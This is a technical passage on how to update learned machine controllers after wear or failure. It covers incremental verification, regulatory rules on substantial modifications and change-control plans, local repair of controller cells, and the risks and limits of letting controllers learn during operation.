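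Incremental verification reuses work from the old proof in the new one. The verifier keeps the pieces into which it divided the operating range and tries them on the new network. In the example, the four pieces used to prove the safety limit for the original machine also work for u = −1.75x with the worn actuator, because 0.4 · 1.75 is again 0.7. Ugare and colleagues reported in 2023 that their incremental tool was on average 2.4 times faster than starting over on image classifiers and 3.8 times faster on the ACAS Xu networks. Speedups of this size save time but don't make it feasible to verify much larger networks.

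The old controller's Lyapunov function may also still work for the new one. Checking whether a known function, such as V = x², decreases under the new controller is much easier than finding a new function.

### Which tests engineers can keep

Evidence about the machine doesn't depend on the policy, so the measurements of the actuator gain, the validation of the simulator and the verification of the fallback controller still hold after an update if the machine hasn't changed. In this case the machine has changed, so engineers need to measure the gain again before they retrain.

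After retraining a policy, engineers have to run the old test cases again, and they need fresh cases if they used the old failures for training. They must also repeat the comparison between the trained network and the installed program. They also need to check any statistical monitor that was trained on normal measurements from the old policy, since it may raise alarms just because the new policy moves the machine differently.

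A local repair preserves much more of the earlier evidence. If a recorded run never entered a region where the commands changed, the repaired controller would have sent the same commands throughout, so the result still stands. Engineers only need to repeat the other runs. By the same reasoning, some of the fleet's operating hours could still count instead of starting again from zero, but only if the machines recorded enough to show which regions they visited.

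### When an update counts as a substantial modification

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's obligations and has to carry out a new conformity assessment. This can apply to a firm that retrains a policy for a machine's owner. The definition in the European Union's regulation covers digital changes as well as physical ones, but a change must meet all of these conditions:

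- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength.

The definition of a substantial modification fits mechanical changes better than changes to a network's weights. Suppose a firm retrains a robot arm to move faster, and the existing scanner can no longer stop the arm in time. If the firm has to add a light curtain and connect it to the safety controls, the modification is substantial. But a retrained policy could also fail more often without requiring a new guard. As the definition is worded, that update would not be substantial, even though it increases the risk.

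In *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, Murphy (2026), a lawyer at the automation company Pilz, considers the definition clearer than the guidance under the old directive. Murphy also warns that responsibilities may be hard to separate when several firms have modified the same complex machine.

A manufacturer can avoid the category by planning its updates, but it must then consider them earlier. Under Recital 32 of the Council of the European Union's text, the original risk assessment should address software updates foreseen at the time of sale. The manufacturer cannot know the future weights, but it can assess the limits it will set on how they change.

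Under Recital 26, a person who modifies one machine in a larger assembly should not have to repeat tests on other machines that the modification doesn't affect. The recital doesn't specify which earlier tests of the modified controller remain valid.

In aviation, every new version of a learned system must go through safety assurance. The FAA says future assurance methods should include "sufficient and proportional strategies" for revisions, so a small change might eventually need less work than a new system. Its roadmap does not specify the details.

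### Change plans agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers agree some updates with it in advance. To do this, a manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

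Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new marketing application for each one. The FDA's guidance also explains which modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The FDA published its draft guidance on predetermined change control plans in April 2023 and the first final version on 4 December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), came out on 18 August 2025. Like other FDA guidance, it is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out.

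A plan for the example machine might allow engineers to change only the strength k of the response u = −kx as the actuator wears. They would measure the gain b and choose k so that, after allowing for measurement error,

0.66 ≤ bk ≤ 0.95.

The factor in the closed loop is then between 0.25 and 0.54, small enough for the machine to settle in five steps. The loop also stays stable if every command arrives one step late, which requires bk to be below 1. With a gain of 0.4, the plan permits any k from 1.65 to 2.37, including 1.75. The plan would also list the proofs and tests for each new value and assess whether the stronger commands wear out the actuator faster. Any other change would need a new assessment.

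The limit on bk protects machines with replaced actuators. If an engineer installed u = −1.75x on a machine with a gain of 0.7, bk would be 1.23. The machine would be stable without a delay but unstable with one, whereas the original controller was stable in both cases. A manufacturer that sends one update to its whole fleet could easily overlook this.

Industrial machinery and aircraft appear to have no full equivalent of these plans. The Machinery Regulation comes closest, because a change the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification, but for most machines no authority examines the plan beforehand. If an independent body has approved the design, the manufacturer must tell it about changes that may affect conformity and get additional approval for them. The AI Act exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the provider specified them at the first assessment. But most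 of the act no longer applies directly to machinery, and it is unclear whether the Commission will include a similar exemption in the new machinery rules.

### Repairing only the commands that cause a failure

Local repair begins with a failed proof. Suppose the version of the example machine that rounds its commands to steps of 0.25, from −1 to 1, has an actuator that has worn to a gain of 0.15. The controller has nine intervals, or cells, each with one constant command.

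Starting at 0.7, the deviation goes to 0.728, 0.761, 0.800, 0.848, 0.905, 0.936, 0.973 and 1.017, so it exceeds the limit on the eighth step. Changing the last command can't prevent this, because the controller is already sending its strongest command by then. Even the strongest command can't bring the worn machine back from a deviation above 0.75 (covered in the section on monitoring), so the last chance to intervene is at 0.728, seven steps before the failure. A command of −1 there reduces the deviation to 0.723.

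The repair therefore changes the command from −0.75 to −1 in the cell from 0.625 to 0.875, makes the mirror-image change on the negative side, and leaves the other seven cells unchanged. Checking all the cells shows that any deviation that starts within 0.7 now stays within 0.7. The machine still doesn't settle, because the repair addressed only the safety limit.

ReachECO, the repair program mentioned in the section on the installed program, automates this search for machines with several state variables. It works with boxes of states and proceeds as follows:

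1. It calculates reachable sets forwards until a box may lead to an unsafe state, or to a state from which it already knows that failure is unavoidable.
2. It tries other commands for that box and follows their consequences. If none is safe for long enough, it goes back one step and requires safety for one step more.
3. It keeps every safe alternative it has found, because two failures may call for different commands in the same cell.
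4. A constraint solver looks for one command per cell that satisfies all the requirements together, preferably close to the original commands.
5. Verification resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect, since new commands can lead to new states.

If the program returns a repaired controller, the proof is complete for the stated number of steps or for unlimited time. Otherwise it reports "unknown", which may mean that no repair exists, that its model of the machine is too conservative, or that the program didn't try the right commands. The table shows results for the three tasks in the paper.

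| Task | Controllers repaired or checked | Extent of the changes | Time for repair and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 | 12.6% of commands on average | 19 seconds on average |
| Docking | 3 | 0, 5 and 3,309 cells | 23, 15 and 65 minutes |
| Car avoiding two obstacles | 1 | 39 cells | 42 seconds |

The cruise controllers' average reward also rose afterwards, from 2,434 to 3,861. When the program knew in advance which states made a collision unavoidable, it took two seconds and changed 8.2% of the commands. Without that information, it had to look further ahead. On a smaller set of starting states, the time rose from 3 to 29 seconds when the program had to find the unavoidable-collision states itself, and to 163 seconds when it didn't store what it found.

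The docking task required following the sets for more than 850 steps. One of the three controllers was safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs before the repair, and it accounted for the 3,309 changed cells. Another needed no changes, and the third had no failures in simulation but still needed changes to five cells before the proof succeeded. For the car, ReachECO changed only the steering, and some of the changed cells lay in regions that the 1,000 simulated runs had rarely visited. Those changes affect few test results, but engineers would still have to repeat every run that entered any of the other changed cells.

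The method requires a controller with a finite number of cells and one constant command in each. The paper uses the lookup circuits described earlier, where the repair is a small additional circuit. An ordinary ReLU network has no such cells, because its command changes continuously with the measurements. The REASSURE method can add local patches to ReLU networks, and it changed only 1.2% of the commands in the cruise-control comparison. However, the verifier in that comparison couldn't handle the patched network, so there was no proof for the closed loop.

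The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of measurements. A circuit with 63 thresholds per measurement divides each measurement's range into 64 intervals, which gives about 17 million cells for four measurements and more than 10¹⁸ for ten. ReachECO doesn't visit them all, but extending the method to larger systems remains future work. The repair also depends on the plant model. If a machine has worn, engineers must first update the gain in the model, or the program will repair the controller for the machine as it was before the wear.

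### The case for learning during operation

Retraining and repair both take time, and some faults leave no time for either. For example, with a gain of 0.15, the original controller exceeds its limit 0.15 seconds after a start at 0.5. A policy with memory can adapt immediately without changing its weights, but usually only to the kinds of variation included in its training. Manufacturers can't simulate every bent linkage, blocked valve or damaged wing, so training won't cover every fault.

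A very simple learning rule is enough to save the example machine. Let the command be u = −kx, start with k = 1, and after every step set

k_new = k_old + 2 · x · x'.

If the machine stays on the same side of its set point, the product is positive and the response becomes stronger. If it overshoots, the response becomes weaker. With the worn actuator, the deviation goes from 0.5 to 0.525, 0.510, 0.454 and 0.373, and it is below 0.05 after 11 steps. By then k has reached its upper limit, which the designer has set at 3.1. (The actuator has to accept commands of up to 1.15.)

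The same rule can also bring a healthy machine close to instability. Suppose a load pushes a machine with a new actuator outwards by 0.05 at every step. The deviation stays slightly positive, so the product is always positive and k keeps rising. At 100 steps a second, k reaches 3.1 in less than ten seconds. The loop is then x' = −0.97x plus the push, and without the limit k would soon pass 3.14, where the machine becomes unstable. The rule responds to a steady load as if the actuator were weak. Control engineers call this parameter drift.

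Adaptive control has also been involved in a fatal accident. In 1967, an X-15 research aircraft went into a dive, and its adaptive control system began to oscillate while its gain stayed high. The aircraft broke up and the pilot died.

### NASA's F-15 flights

NASA and Boeing tested fixed and learning networks on the same highly modified F-15. In the first programme, they trained a network on the ground with wind-tunnel data. The network supplied numbers describing how the aircraft would respond at its current speed and altitude, and a conventional control program used them to calculate commands for the control surfaces.

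The network first flew in passive mode, sending its outputs only to the recording equipment so that engineers could compare them with the aircraft's actual behaviour before the controller used them. In flights that ended in April 1999, the network supplied its outputs to the controller at subsonic and supersonic speeds, and the pilot could switch back quickly to the conventional flight controls. This was an early example of a fixed learned component in a flight-control loop, although the network was closer to a compact table of aerodynamic data than to a complete policy.

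In the second programme, networks learned in flight, adding corrections to a conventional controller's commands whenever the aircraft didn't respond as intended. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 on flights in which engineers simulated a stuck stabilator (a movable horizontal tail surface). Test pilots flew in formation with and without the learning. With learning, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, but in roll it tended towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response keep reinforcing each other.

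The flights therefore support both sides. Learning helped with a serious fault, but it also changed how the aircraft behaved while the pilot was learning to handle it. A proof would have missed that problem unless it included a model of the pilot as well as the network and aircraft. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from a research aircraft with test pilots and a conventional system in reserve.

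### Ways to limit what a controller can learn

One approach is to restrict the learned part's authority. Suppose the fixed command is −x, and the learning program may add a correction of at most a in either direction. With an actuator gain b between 0.2 and 1.2, the largest deviation after a start within the limit is

(1.2 − b) + ba.

This must not exceed 1. With a new actuator, the learned part can do no harm as long as its authority a is at most 0.71. The safe authority falls to 0.5 at a gain of 0.4 and to 0.048 at a gain of 0.21, and below 0.2 there is none. The correction is most useful on a badly worn machine, where a wrong correction is also most dangerous. A designer who wants the guarantee to hold for all permitted wear has to give the learned part almost no authority.

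Limiting the parameters can work better. If k stays between 1 and 3.1, the closed-loop factor stays between −0.97 and 0.99 for every gain from 0.21 to 0.7, so no sequence of updates can make the deviation grow. At the extremes, though, the loop tolerates repeated pushes of only 0.03 or 0.01, so a real designer would need tighter limits or a smaller range of wear.

Such limits are practical only if few parameters change. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues kept the number small in Neural-Fly, a 2022 drone controller for strong winds. They trained a network on 12 minutes of flight data and kept it fixed in flight, while a conventional adaptive method adjusted only the coefficients that combined its outputs. An engineer then needs safe limits for a handful of numbers instead of thousands.

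A third possibility is to check each update before the machine uses it. The learning program produces a candidate while the current controller keeps running the machine, which switches to the candidate only if a verifier's proof succeeds. The machine then runs a sequence of fixed controllers, each with its own proof. The cruise-control proofs took seconds for the lookup circuits and minutes for Teuber and colleagues' network, so this method could adapt the controller to gradual wear but would be too slow for a sudden fault.

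The verifier's model must also stay accurate as the machine changes. If the model still uses a gain of 0.7 when the true gain is 0.15, the verifier will approve k = 1, and the deviation will grow. No person reviews the individual updates, so an error in the verifier or its model could lead to the automatic release of a bad controller.

Recent work combines learning with checks of this kind, but mostly in laboratories and simulations. In Lippi's simulations, described in the first section, the learning network did far better than the frozen one when its steps were small and bounded, and far worse when they were large and unbounded. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2025) use violations that a runtime monitor detects as new training data for both the controller and its certificate. Maderbacher and colleagues (2025) let a performance-oriented controller act only in a region from which a verified baseline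 controller can recover. This approach could also work for a learning controller, but the guarantee would come from the baseline controller and would hold only while the recovery region remained correct as the machine wore.

### What each option costs

| | New version | Local repair | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | New proofs and test results for the whole policy | A new proof, plus repeated runs through the changed cells | Proof that everything the controller can learn is safe |
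| Delay | Retraining, testing, approval and installation | Seconds to about an hour of calculation in published cases, then approval and installation | A few steps for simple rules, longer with a check of each update |
| Performance | Can improve, or get worse, anywhere in the operating range | Mainly restores the failed requirement | Can suit each machine, but only within its limits |

Depending on the failure rate that the manufacturer has to demonstrate, a new version may be delayed by anything from days to years while a fleet of 100 machines operates without a dangerous failure. A manufacturer that relies on such evidence can't retrain every month, but one that relies on a complete proof might be able to.

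Gradual wear rarely justifies letting a controller keep learning in operation, because a daily test movement can reveal the wear early enough for engineers to prepare a new version of it. Learning is more attractive after sudden damage when stopping is unsafe and the fixed fallback no longer works, as in an aircraft with a jammed tail surface. Most factory machines can stop safely instead.

For the example machine, replacing the actuator may be the cheapest solution. If the new actuator's measured gain is within the range the original evidence covers, the loop is x' = 0.5x again, and the manufacturer can keep the existing weights, proofs and test results.
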